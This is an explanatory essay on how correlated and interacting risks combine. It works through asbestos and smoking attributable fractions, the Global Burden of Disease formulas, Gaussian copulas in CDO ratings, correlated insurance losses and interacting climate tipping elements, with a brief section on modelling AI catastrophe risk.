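The mistake is to treat the fractions as separate parts of one total. Suppose a health department credits an anti-smoking campaign with preventing 544 of the 602 deaths and an asbestos ban with preventing 479. That makes 1,023 prevented deaths, but the two measures together can prevent only 591. If the campaign comes first, it prevents 544 and the ban prevents another 47. If the ban comes first, it prevents 479 and the campaign prevents another 112. The data don't determine how to divide credit for the shared 432, but there are conventions for doing so, such as Shapley attribution, which averages over the possible orders.

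Subtracting a fraction from 100% causes similar confusion. Asbestos accounts for 80% of these deaths, but smoking's share is not the remaining 20%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a version of this mistake in breast cancer research, where people have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease is not understood. Cancers in the 25% may also have required a cause that nobody has identified.

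The 90% for smoking also assumes that the men had never smoked, and a campaign can now only get them to quit. The ASCO Post, reporting on a later study of North American insulators, gives lung cancer death rates of 177 per 10,000 among current smokers and about half that, 90 per 10,000, among those who had quit, over the ten years after quitting. Only men who had quit more than 30 years earlier had a rate close to that of men who had never smoked.

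### Causes that are only sufficient together

The 1976 account of causation by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explains why such shares have no upper limit. As *Educational note* summarises it, a disease results from a combination of component causes that are together sufficient to produce it. Most diseases have several such combinations, and one component can belong to more than one of them. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that each combination must be minimal, so that leaving out any component would prevent the outcome. Drinking contaminated water, for example, gives someone cholera only if other factors are also present. If contaminated water is part of every combination that leads to cholera, it is a necessary cause.

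*The causal pie model* paraphrases Rothman's example of a light at home, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, the room stays dark, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and the system has "500% causality".

This is the logic of a fault tree. An AND-gate joins the components of each sufficient cause, and an OR-gate joins the different sufficient causes of a disease. Rothman's condition that a combination be minimal excludes unnecessary components, as Boolean reduction does. In the generator example, where power fails if the fuel supply fails or both engines do, a blackout caused by the two engines is 100% attributable to each of them.

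Shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose 100 people drink from a well that contains two poisons, each in a deadly dose. Removing only one poison would save nobody, so each has an attributable fraction of zero, but removing both would save everyone. Gatto and Campbell (2010) call such causes redundant in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*. They argue that some redundancy is always present, and that it can make a real cause of disease look harmless in a study.

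The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins therefore distinguished excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. In the well example, neither poison has any excess cases, but every death is an etiologic case for at least one of them. An attributable fraction measures excess cases, so a government can use it to estimate what removing one poison would achieve, but it would be a bad guide to whether that poison is dangerous.

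### Interaction depends on the scale

Smoking and asbestos show a very large interaction on a difference scale and almost none on a ratio scale. If each exposure added a fixed number of deaths, the death rate with both would be 11 + 47 + 112 = 170. The observed rate was 602, three and a half times as high. If each exposure multiplied the rate by a fixed ratio, the rate with both would be 5.2 × 10.9, or about 57, times the unexposed rate. The observed ratio was 53.

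Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, use an index for each scale. With R for the risk in each group, the synergy index compares the extra risk from both exposures with the sum of the separate extra risks:

S = (R_both − R_neither) / (R_asbestos + R_smoking − 2 × R_neither)

The multiplicative index compares the joint risk with the one that multiplying the ratios would give:

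V = (R_neither × R_both) / (R_asbestos × R_smoking)

In both cases a value of 1 means no interaction on that scale. The 1979 rates give S = 3.7 and V = 0.93.

The vocabulary can be confusing because the same kind of pattern can be described in terms that sound contradictory. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes the 1979 result as an almost pure multiplicative effect. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* describes this kind of pattern as an absence of multiplicative interactions, because it uses "interaction" to mean a departure from multiplication.

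The additive scale roughly fits a list of separate causes, and the multiplicative scale a chain of steps. Ngamwong and colleagues explain that exposures with unrelated mechanisms produce additive effects, while multiplication can arise when a disease requires two or more processes in series. Suppose a cell must go through two changes to become cancerous, and smoking makes the first ten times as likely while asbestos makes the second five times as likely. A man with both exposures then has fifty times the risk of a man with neither. If the two exposures instead caused cancer by separate routes, their extra risks would add up, at least while the risks were small.

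The difference scale matters more for deciding whom to protect. At the rates in the table, keeping 100,000 smokers away from asbestos for their working lives would prevent 479 deaths a year, compared with 47 for the same number of non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the death rate about fivefold in both groups. Ngamwong and colleagues conclude that regulators should take smoking into account when they set exposure limits for asbestos.

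### How well the multiplication holds up

The 1979 study recorded 276 lung cancer deaths among the insulation workers, but only four were in men who had never smoked, according to a table in Muscat (1995). A 95% confidence interval for a count of four runs from about 1 to 10, so the true value behind the estimated rate of 58 could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 149. Across that range, the share attributable to smoking is fairly stable, at 75% to 97%, but the multiplicative index could be anything from 0.4 to 3.4.

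Most later studies found a joint effect smaller than the product of the separate effects. In the study of insulators that The ASCO Post describes, asbestos alone again raised the death rate 5.2-fold, but asbestos and smoking together raised it about 28-fold, roughly half the 1979 figure. Among smokers with asbestosis (lung scarring caused by asbestos), the increase was 36.8-fold.

Ngamwong and colleagues pooled 17 studies. Ten were case-control studies, which start with patients and look back at their exposures, and seven were cohort studies, which follow exposed people over time.

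| | Synergy index S (95% interval) | Multiplicative index V (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control studies | 1.44 (1.26–1.77) | 0.91 (0.63–1.30) |
| Cohort studies | 1.11 (1.00–1.28) | 0.51 (0.31–0.85) |

The case-control studies are consistent with the risks from smoking and asbestos multiplying. In the cohort studies, the joint effect is about half what multiplying the risks would give, and only slightly more than adding them would. The studies also defined exposure differently. One grouped men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day with non-smokers, which would make smoking look less harmful than it is.

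In the case-control studies, compared with people who had neither exposure, the odds of lung cancer were 1.70 times as high with asbestos alone, 5.65 times with smoking alone and 8.70 times with both. If we treat these odds ratios as risk ratios, smoking accounts for 80% of the cases among people with both exposures and asbestos for 35%. The total is 116%, which is still above 100% but much lower than 170%.

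Some of the cohorts in *Absence of multiplicative interactions* showed no significant departure from either an additive or a multiplicative model. The two models cannot both be exactly right if each exposure raises the risk. A fivefold and a tenfold risk combine to give a 14-fold risk if their effects add and a 50-fold risk if they multiply. A study that rejects neither model has too few deaths to tell them apart, so it is not evidence that neither exposure changes the other's effect.

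### Multipliers that push a probability past 1

Multiplying by a risk ratio works when the starting risk is 11 deaths per 100,000, but it can give an impossible probability when the starting risk is high. Suppose a long power outage has a 20% chance in an ordinary year, and a new threat makes outages "ten times as likely". Multiplying 20% by ten gives 200%.

Applying the factor to the odds avoids this. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Ten times that is 2.5, which converts back to a probability of 71%. Another option is to multiply the outage rate by ten. The 80% chance of no outage that year then becomes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the chance of at least one outage is 89%.

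Both answers are possible probabilities, and they differ by 18 percentage points, so a modeller has to know which quantity the factor of ten originally described. With a starting probability of 0.1%, all three methods give about 1%, so people who work with rare diseases can often ignore the distinction. The choice of scale also affects whether two factors appear to interact, since factors that exactly multiply the odds look less than multiplicative on the probability scale.

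### The Global Burden of Disease formula

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much ill health each of 88 risk factors causes worldwide. It measures ill health in disability-adjusted life-years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Its risk factors are things that raise the chance of disease, such as smoking or air pollution. The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the concept of a risk factor to existential risk.

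For each risk factor and disease, the researchers estimate a population attributable fraction. This is the share of the disease that would disappear if everyone's exposure fell to the safest achievable level, which Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, illustrate with zero smoking and a systolic blood pressure of 120. If a fraction p of the population has an exposure that multiplies the risk by RR, then

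share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With the smoking ratio of 10.9 and a population in which 20% smoke, the share is 66%.

Each share assumes that exposure to the other risk factors stays the same. As the researchers explain in *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, the shares can therefore add up to more than 100% for some conditions, such as cardiovascular diseases. To get a combined share, the study starts from a formula that looks like the one for at least one event on a list:

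combined share = 1 − ∏(1 − share)

*Comparison of Methods Used to Estimate the Global Burden of Disease* gives the example of two risk factors with shares of 20% and 10%, which combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The formula assumes that having one exposure does not make a person more likely to have the other, and that the risk ratios multiply. Each exposure then multiplies the population's average risk by M = 1 + p(RR − 1), where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the risk ratio. Removing one exposure leaves 1/M of the risk, which equals 1 − share. Removing several leaves the product of their 1 − share terms.

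The asbestos workers show how much the shares of blame depend on whether the ratios multiply. Everyone in this group has both exposures, so differences in who has which exposure play no part. The table keeps the 1979 rates for each exposure alone and varies the rate for both together. The middle row uses the 28-fold increase from the later insulator study, and the last row assumes that the effects add.

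| Death rate with both exposures | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Plain sum | Formula | True combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 | 90% | 80% | 170% | 98% | 98% |
| 308 | 81% | 60% | 141% | 92% | 96% |
| 170 | 66% | 28% | 94% | 75% | 94% |

The formula works very well for the 1979 data. If the effects add, however, the plain sum of the attributable fractions is correct and the formula's result is 18 points too low. *Population fraction of Parkinson's disease attributable to preventable risk factors* reports testing each pair of exposures for interaction before using the formula and finding no sign of any. That is a sensible precaution, though a small study could easily miss an interaction.

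Exposures also tend to cluster. Smokers, for example, are more likely to drink. According to *Comparison of Methods*, this should make the formula overstate the combined share. Suppose half the population both smokes and drinks and the other half does neither. Each habit doubles the risk of some disease, and the two together quadruple it. The average risk is then 2.5 times the base. Removing one habit would lower it to 1.5 times the base, so each habit's share is 40%. The formula combines these shares into 64%, but the true figure is 60%. An analyst who calculates each share from only the prevalence and the risk ratio ignores the clustering and gets 33%, which the formula turns into a combined share of 56%. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the combined share, depending on how the analyst calculated the separate shares.

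### Risks that act through other risks

A salty diet raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure damages the heart. Epidemiologists call this mediation. Salt's share of the blame properly includes the damage done through blood pressure, because eating less salt would prevent it. Blood pressure's share includes the same damage, because lowering blood pressure by other means would also prevent it. Combining the two shares as if they were separate counts that damage twice.

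The Global Burden of Disease study corrects for this with a table of mediation factors. Each one is the fraction of a risk factor's effect that passes through another risk factor. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* sets out the adjusted formula, as used with the study's 2019 edition:

combined share = 1 − ∏ⱼ [1 − shareⱼ × ∏ᵢ(1 − MFⱼᵢ)]

where MFⱼᵢ is the fraction of risk j's effect that acts through risk i. Suppose salt has a 20% share of some heart disease, blood pressure has a 50% share, and 80% of salt's effect goes through blood pressure. The unadjusted formula gives 60%. The adjusted one keeps only the 4% that salt does by other routes, and gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.5 = 52%. When someone asks about salt by itself, the answer is still 20%.

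The correction needs a causal diagram, which researchers can revise. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition, covering 2023 and including 165 mediated pairs of risks and outcomes. Earlier editions assumed that lead exposure caused ischaemic heart disease (reduced blood flow to the heart through narrowed arteries) only by raising blood pressure. With a mediation factor of 100%, lead would add nothing to a total that already included blood pressure. The new edition estimates lead's effect on the disease directly. Mediation factors also don't correct for the clustering of smoking and drinking, because neither habit has to act through the other.

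The world lost 2.80 billion years of healthy life in 2023. Hay and colleagues attribute 28.9% of this loss to behavioural risks such as smoking and poor diet, 18.1% to metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, and 16.0% to environmental and occupational risks. These shares add up to 63.0%, but the share for all 88 risk factors combined is 45.5%. The sum is too high by about 490 million years because it counts some of the loss under more than one type of risk.

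Applying 1 − ∏(1 − share) to the three group totals gives 51%, which does not match the published figure either. The study combines the risks within each disease before adding up the diseases, and the different groups of risks often damage the same organs, especially the heart. Combining the worldwide totals averages over diseases before multiplying, which is the same mistake as multiplying outage probabilities after averaging them over years with and without the hacking tool. Mediation lowers the published figure further, since much of the metabolic damage begins with what people eat.

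## Mortgage and storm losses driven by one factor

Lenders and insurers need to know how often many losses occur together, as well as the average loss. In the 2000s, banks turned trillions of dollars of risky loans into securities whose safety depended on how likely many of the loans were to default together.

### Safe slices of risky loans

A bank can pool many loans and sell claims on the repayments. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), it divides these claims into slices called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, then the mezzanine tranche, and the senior tranche only after the other two have lost everything.

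*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example in which two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, are pooled and divided into two slices. The junior slice fails if either bond defaults (an OR-gate), and the senior slice fails only if both do (an AND-gate). If defaults are independent, the junior slice fails 19% of the time and the senior slice 1%. If the bonds always default together, each slice fails 10% of the time, so neither is safer than a single bond.

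Banks could also repeat the process by pooling the junior slices from two such pairs and slicing the pool again. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior slice fails 3.6% of the time (19% × 19%). It consists entirely of the riskiest pieces, yet looks safer than the original bonds. A CDO made from slices of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

Investors bought these slices based largely on their credit ratings. Coval and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of structured products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

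### The one-factor Gaussian copula

An agency rating a slice needs the probability of every possible number of defaults. A copula supplies this by joining the borrowers' separate default probabilities into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the use of copulas in credit modelling to David Li, who had trained in actuarial science. Actuaries were using copulas to value annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying. Li treated a company's default like a death. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek had already built what amounts to a simpler version for bank loans.

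Modellers mostly chose the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution. In its one-factor form, each borrower has a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √ρ·z + √(1 − ρ)·εᵢ

Here z is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The number ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the overall default probability is p whatever the value of ρ. For a given state of the economy, the default probability is

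P(default | z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·z) / √(1 − ρ)]

Once z is fixed, defaults are independent. The economy plays the same role as the hacking tool in the outage example, but has a continuous range of states instead of two.

Suppose ten loans each have a 10% chance of default overall, with ρ = 0.3. In an average economy, where z = 0, the chance of default is 6.3%. In a slump with z = −2, it is Φ[(−1.282 + 1.095) / 0.837] = Φ(−0.22), or 41%. A slump at least this severe occurs about one time in 44. With ρ = 0.8, the chance of default is 0.2% in the average economy and 87% in the slump. Averaging over all states of the economy gives the following results.

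| Defaults among ten loans | Independent | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 50.5% | 73.8% |
| One to three | 63.9% | 42.9% | 15.1% |
| Four or more | 1.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The expected number of defaults is one in every column. If the junior slice covers the first three defaults, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 makes a loss on the senior slice five times as likely. The holders of the junior slice gain because they more often lose nothing.

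### How sensitive the ratings were

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it did. The correlation between defaults was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. The junior slice of each pool took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine slice the next 6%, and the senior slice the rest. The mezzanine slice defaulted 2.07% of the time, which was low enough for the lowest investment-grade rating, and the senior slice earned AAA. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine slices and divided the new pool in the same way, and its mezzanine slice earned AAA.

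That second AAA rating was sensitive to the simulation's assumptions. Raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% cut the rating to a BBB grade, and at 10% the slice lost half its expected payoff. Doubling the correlation within each pool to 0.40 cut the rating to a B grade, well below investment grade. The original senior slice held up better, falling only to an A grade when the correlation doubled. The simulation also understated the risk by assuming that the 40 pools had nothing in common, since a national fall in house prices would hit every pool of mortgages.

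Real products often had this two-layer structure. Banks pooled subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) into mortgage-backed securities, then pooled slices of those securities into CDOs. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the three-year default probabilities in the software of the rating agency Standard & Poor's with what happened to US subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

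| Rating of the mortgage security | Assumed three-year default probability | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

These figures are for the mortgage securities. The CDOs built from such securities did even worse, with events of default in over 80% of those issued in 2007. The International Monetary Fund estimated total losses on the CDOs at $290 billion.

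Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, the same value it used for companies in the same industry. Around 2006, a few specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly, out of curiosity, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They were not responsible for rating these products and thought their method simplistic, so they never wrote up the work.

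MacKenzie attributes the gap to counting the benefit of diversification twice. Each mortgage security pooled loans from many places, which evened out individual bad luck and local slumps, and the agency's mortgage team allowed for this in its rating. The CDO team then pooled the securities and allowed for diversification again. But most of the remaining risk came from causes that affected all the securities, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, which further pooling could do little to reduce. For CDO-squareds built from company debt, one team rated both layers, so it merged the underlying pools and counted the benefit once.

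### Why the Gaussian copula loses the extremes

Critics of the Gaussian copula often point to its lack of tail dependence, the tendency of two variables to take extreme values together. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) defines tail dependence as the limit, as r approaches 100, of the probability that one loss exceeds its r-th percentile given that another loss exceeds its own r-th percentile. For normal variables, this limit is zero unless they are perfectly correlated.

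With ρ = 0.3, if one borrower has a score in the worst tenth, the chance that a second borrower does too is 21.6%. For the worst hundredth, the chance is 5.6%, and for the worst thousandth it is 1.5%. That last figure is fifteen times what it would be under independence, but the chance keeps falling towards zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme.

The reason is that when one borrower's score is x, the other's averages only 0.3x, with a spread that does not depend on x. At the threshold for the worst hundredth, x is −2.33 and the other score averages −0.70. At the threshold for the worst thousandth, the figures are −3.09 and −0.93. The gap widens from 1.6 to 2.2, so the second borrower needs increasingly bad luck of its own to reach the same threshold.

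The Student t copula behaves differently because it divides all the scores by the same random number, which is occasionally close to zero and makes every score extreme at once. With ρ = 0.3 and four degrees of freedom (a setting for how often this happens), the chance of one extreme loss given another levels off at about 16% as the threshold for "extreme" rises. In the beta-factor model of reactor failures, the chance that a second component fails with the first also never drops below β.

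### The formula or its inputs

In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) called Li's formula instrumental in causing the losses in the crash. He wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about the formula's limitations because it was making them so much money.

Changing the formula's inputs shows how much they mattered. With the assumed default probability for BBB securities, 0.488%, and ρ = 0.3, at least 56% of a large pool will default only if z falls to −4.95 or lower, which has a probability of about one in 2.7 million. With ρ = 0.8, that probability rises to one in 660, and if the default probability is also raised to 5%, it rises to one in 36. The formula is the same Gaussian copula in all three cases, so better inputs alone would have made the disaster look quite possible.

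Many users also knew that the model was flawed. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, report that five of the eight modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those opinions were negative. The fifth modeller, who came closest to defending it, said that it tends to underestimate extreme events. Users kept the model because everyone else used it. A trader who sold a ten-year product wanted to book the expected profit at once, and the bank's accountants were more likely to accept a valuation from the standard model.

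The investment banks' derivatives departments, where these modellers worked, lost around a billion dollars, which a large bank can survive. The losses that crippled banks, such as Citigroup's $34 billion, came from CDOs of mortgage securities, where the copula mattered mainly through the credit ratings. The rating agencies had estimated default rates from years in which house prices rose almost continuously. Some CDO builders ran optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still get large AAA slices, and the highest-yielding securities are usually those the market considers riskiest.

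The model behind the ratings may have contributed to the defaults it was meant to predict. CDOs bought about 90% of new BBB slices of subprime securities, displacing investors who used to examine the mortgages carefully. MacKenzie thinks it plausible, though unproven, that this helped lower lending standards.

Other evidence also points away from the mathematics as the cause of the crisis. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) answer criticism of the industry's models and discuss the drawbacks of the Gaussian copula. The causes of the crisis listed in their later slides include securitisation, the rating agencies and blindness to risk in a competitive race. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received.

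Banks and insurers had similar doubts about the models they used to add up risks across a firm. The Joint Forum's *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), a report by financial regulators, found that few users believed an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% was really a one-in-1,000-year event. It found no evidence that these models had contributed to any failures during the financial crisis, and little interest in changing them.

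The formula was still a poor choice for rating the safest slices. It summarised all the dependence in a correlation that nobody could observe directly, and a wrong value was hard to notice while few borrowers were defaulting. But replacing it with a t copula, with the same default probabilities and ρ, would not have corrected the largest errors.

### Small correlations in large insurance portfolios

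An insurer with many policies can get into trouble even if the correlation between any two is close to zero. If each of N policies has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total claims is

σ√N × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The first part, σ√N, is the standard deviation if losses are independent. With 1,000 policies and a correlation of 0.02, the second part is √20.98, so the standard deviation is about 4.6 times as large. With ten policies it would be only 9% larger. The effect grows with the number of policies because each pair adds a small covariance to the variance of the total loss, and 1,000 policies contain 499,500 pairs.

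When claims share a common driver, selling more policies does little to reduce an insurer's risk, much as a third generator adds little protection when one cause can stop all three. If claims were independent, growing from 1,000 policies to 10,000 would reduce the standard deviation of the average claim by 68%. With a correlation of 0.02 between claims, the reduction would be only 2%.

Such correlations are very hard to detect by comparing places two at a time. Kousky and Cooke compared flood insurance claims in randomly chosen pairs of US counties from 1980 to 2006. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91% of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when they compared the total claims of one random group of 100 counties with those of another, the average correlation was 0.23. With groups of 500 counties, it was 0.71.

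Kousky and Cooke also calculate how this affects the price of insurance. Suppose 10,000 homeowners each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 per policy. To keep its chance of insolvency below 0.5%, an insurer that raises all its money from premiums must charge about $126 if the losses are independent and $911 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. A homeowner with $20,000 and a standard aversion to risk would pay only about $200, so the market would collapse at the higher premium. The $911 is rough because it assumes total claims are normally distributed, which is doubtful when the correlation is that strong.

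Tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, can make matters worse. Flood and wind damage in Florida are often unrelated, since a river can rise without a gale, but a severe hurricane causes both. Kousky and Cooke ranked monthly claims by county for 2002 to 2006 and found that very high wind claims and very high flood claims tended to coincide. They also simulated barely correlated losses and added them up in groups of 40. The sums showed clear tail dependence when the simulation used a copula with a little of it, but no visible tail dependence when it used the Gaussian copula.

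### Wind and flood losses that share the number of storms

Two kinds of loss can be correlated even if neither affects the other and storms that are bad for one are unlikely to be bad for the other. Jones, Stephenson and Priestley (2026), in *Collective risk modelling of multi-peril events*, study wind and rain from European storms. A year with many storms has more chances for both kinds of damage, so the yearly losses tend to rise and fall together. Insurers commonly model the two separately and assume that these yearly losses are independent.

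In the simplest of the three models that Jones and colleagues consider, the wind and rain in any one storm are independent. The covariance between the yearly totals then comes entirely from the number of storms, N:

Cov(total wind loss, total flood loss) = Var(N) × (mean wind loss per storm) × (mean flood loss per storm)

Suppose that, for each kind of loss, the standard deviation per storm equals the mean. If storms arrive at random, so that the variance of N equals its mean, the correlation between the yearly totals is 0.5. If storms cluster in certain years, so that the variance of N is twice its mean, the correlation rises to 0.67.

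Counting only severe damage weakens the effect. Suppose storms arrive at random, and one in ten causes any wind loss and one in ten, independently, causes any flood loss. The correlation between wind and flood losses then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, though it stays positive however rare the damage becomes. In the European data, the correlation drops below zero in many places when only extreme wind and rain are counted.

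The simplest model cannot produce this result. The second model allows wind and rain to be correlated within a storm, so it can produce negative correlations. Only the third, which also lets the typical wind and rain vary from year to year, matches their size. Jones and colleagues suggest that one reason for this variation may be how long storms stay near a place. An insurer that assumes independence could therefore underestimate how often moderate wind and flood losses occur in the same year, and overestimate how often extreme ones do.

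### What a copula for AI risk would need

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues proposed adapting a set of quantitative methods, including copulas, to advanced AI. Copulas are appealing because one team could estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and another the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism, and a copula could then join the two estimates.

The modeller would still have to supply the connection as a number. Ten pathways have 45 pairwise correlations. A one-factor model needs at most ten numbers, but it assumes that a single driver accounts for all the dependence. The modeller would also have to choose a copula. If two AI catastrophes each have a 1% chance per year and ρ = 0.3, both happen in the same year about once in 1,800 years under the Gaussian copula, but more often than once in 620 years under the t copula with four degrees of freedom. No record of AI incidents will be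 long enough to decide between the two copulas, and Touzet and colleagues note that historical data on AI are lacking.

Records of smaller incidents might give a rough value for ρ, but the mortgage data show that dependence estimated in good years can be wrong for bad ones. Touzet and colleagues recommend questioning experts in a structured way and checking how accurate their past estimates have been. Experts would probably find it easier to estimate how likely one catastrophe is, given that another has happened, than a correlation between hidden scores.

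If the modeller can name the common driver, such as the spread of an AI capability, it may be better to estimate each pathway's probability at several levels of that driver, as in a Bayesian network. This replaces the abstract z with something measurable. It would require data on how much harm increases as a capability spreads, but according to Touzet and colleagues, most published estimates measure only what the models can do.

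## Climate tipping points with a shared driver and mutual effects

Climate scientists often know the physical reasons why disasters might occur together, so they can model a common driver and the disasters' effects on each other as separate parts of the same calculation, instead of using a copula.

A tipping element is a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, that changes drastically once warming passes a threshold. Beyond that point the change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Global warming is a common driver of tipping elements, which also affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland, for instance, can weaken currents in the Atlantic.

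Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) included both kinds of dependence in one model in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*. The model has four elements: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north.

### One equation for each element

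Each element i has a state xᵢ, which is −1 today and about +1 once the element has tipped. It changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = [−xᵢ³ + xᵢ + 0.385 × ΔT/Tᵢ + d × ∑ⱼ (sᵢⱼ/10)(xⱼ + 1)] / τᵢ

The terms −xᵢ³ + xᵢ pull the element towards −1 or +1, whichever is nearer. The next term is the push from warming, where ΔT is the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times and Tᵢ is the element's own threshold. The sum adds the pushes from the other elements, where sᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from element j to element i, and d scales all the links together. An element still at −1 has no effect on the others, because xⱼ + 1 is zero. The timescale τᵢ sets how fast the element changes, and ranges from 50 years for the Amazon to 4,900 years for Greenland.

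An element tips when the combined push from warming and from its neighbours exceeds 0.385. Suppose the AMOC has a threshold of 4°C and the world has warmed by 2°C. Warming then supplies a push of 0.19, half the amount needed. If Greenland tips, with d = 0.2 and a link strength of 5, it adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20. The total is 0.39, so the AMOC collapses too. In this example, Greenland's ice loss has about the same effect on the AMOC as another 2°C of warming.

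Nobody knows the thresholds precisely, so Wunderling and colleagues drew them at random from ranges in the literature: 0.8–3.2°C for Greenland, 0.8–5.5°C for West Antarctica, 3.5–4.5°C for the Amazon and 3.5–6.0°C for the AMOC. They took the link strengths from a 2009 survey in which experts estimated how much the tipping of one element would change the probability of another tipping.

| Link | Range of strengths | Mechanism |
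|---|---|---|
| Greenland to AMOC | +1 to +10 | Fresh meltwater |
| Greenland to West Antarctica | +1 to +10 | Sea level rise |
| West Antarctica to Greenland | +1 to +2 | Sea level rise |
| AMOC to West Antarctica | +1 to +1.5 | Heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
| AMOC to Greenland | −1 to −10 | Less heat flows north |
| West Antarctica to AMOC | Unclear, up to ±3 | Meltwater has competing effects |
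| AMOC to Amazon | Unclear, up to ±4 | Rainfall shifts |

The researchers tried a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for each of the two unclear links, which makes nine networks. They took 100 random draws for each network, so they ran the model 900 times at every combination of warming (0 to 8°C) and d (0 to 1), or about 3.7 million times in all.

### Switching the couplings off and on

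When d is zero, each element responds only to warming. Comparing those runs with runs where d is positive shows the effect of the interactions.

At 2°C of warming, Greenland has a 50% chance of having passed its threshold and West Antarctica a 26% chance, while the AMOC and the Amazon cannot have passed theirs. Because the thresholds are drawn independently, the chance that at least one element tips without couplings is 1 − 0.50 × 0.74, or 63%. With couplings, Wunderling and colleagues found 61%. The maximum coupling strength they allowed did not change this figure, but it did affect how many elements tipped together.

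| Maximum d | No tipping by 2°C | One element | Two together | Three together | Four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 39% | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| 1.00 | 39% | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% |

In the outage example, too, a power failure that made communications more fragile did not change the chance of at least one outage. Elements close to their thresholds do push their neighbours slightly before tipping, but on balance this made no visible difference to the total. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) concludes that interacting elements carry a substantially greater cumulative risk than studying them in isolation suggests. In this model, that holds for the number of elements that tip by 2°C, but not for the chance that at least one tips.

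The columns for two or more elements count what the researchers call cascades, meaning any group of elements that tip within the same 0.1°C step of warming. This definition includes coincidences, but they are rare at low temperatures. With the couplings off, Greenland and West Antarctica would tip in the same step by 2°C in only about 1% of runs. Interaction therefore accounts for nearly all of the 39% of runs with cascades in the bottom row. It accounts for every cascade of three or four elements, since these must include the AMOC or the Amazon.

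Cascades begin at about 1°C of warming, and most occur between 1°C and 3°C. Above 3°C they become less common because most elements have already passed their own thresholds. Wunderling and colleagues report the frequency at each temperature only relative to the peak, so their figures don't give the chance of a cascade at, say, 1.5°C. Greenland starts up to 65% of cascades, although this partly reflects the counting rule, under which the initiator is the element whose own threshold is closest to the current temperature.

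*Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades* (Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2023) used the same equations with updated thresholds to measure how the couplings affect the number of tipped elements. In runs where warming eventually settled at 2°C, raising d from 0 to 0.3 increased the average number of tipped elements by 49%. Raising it further added only about 12%.

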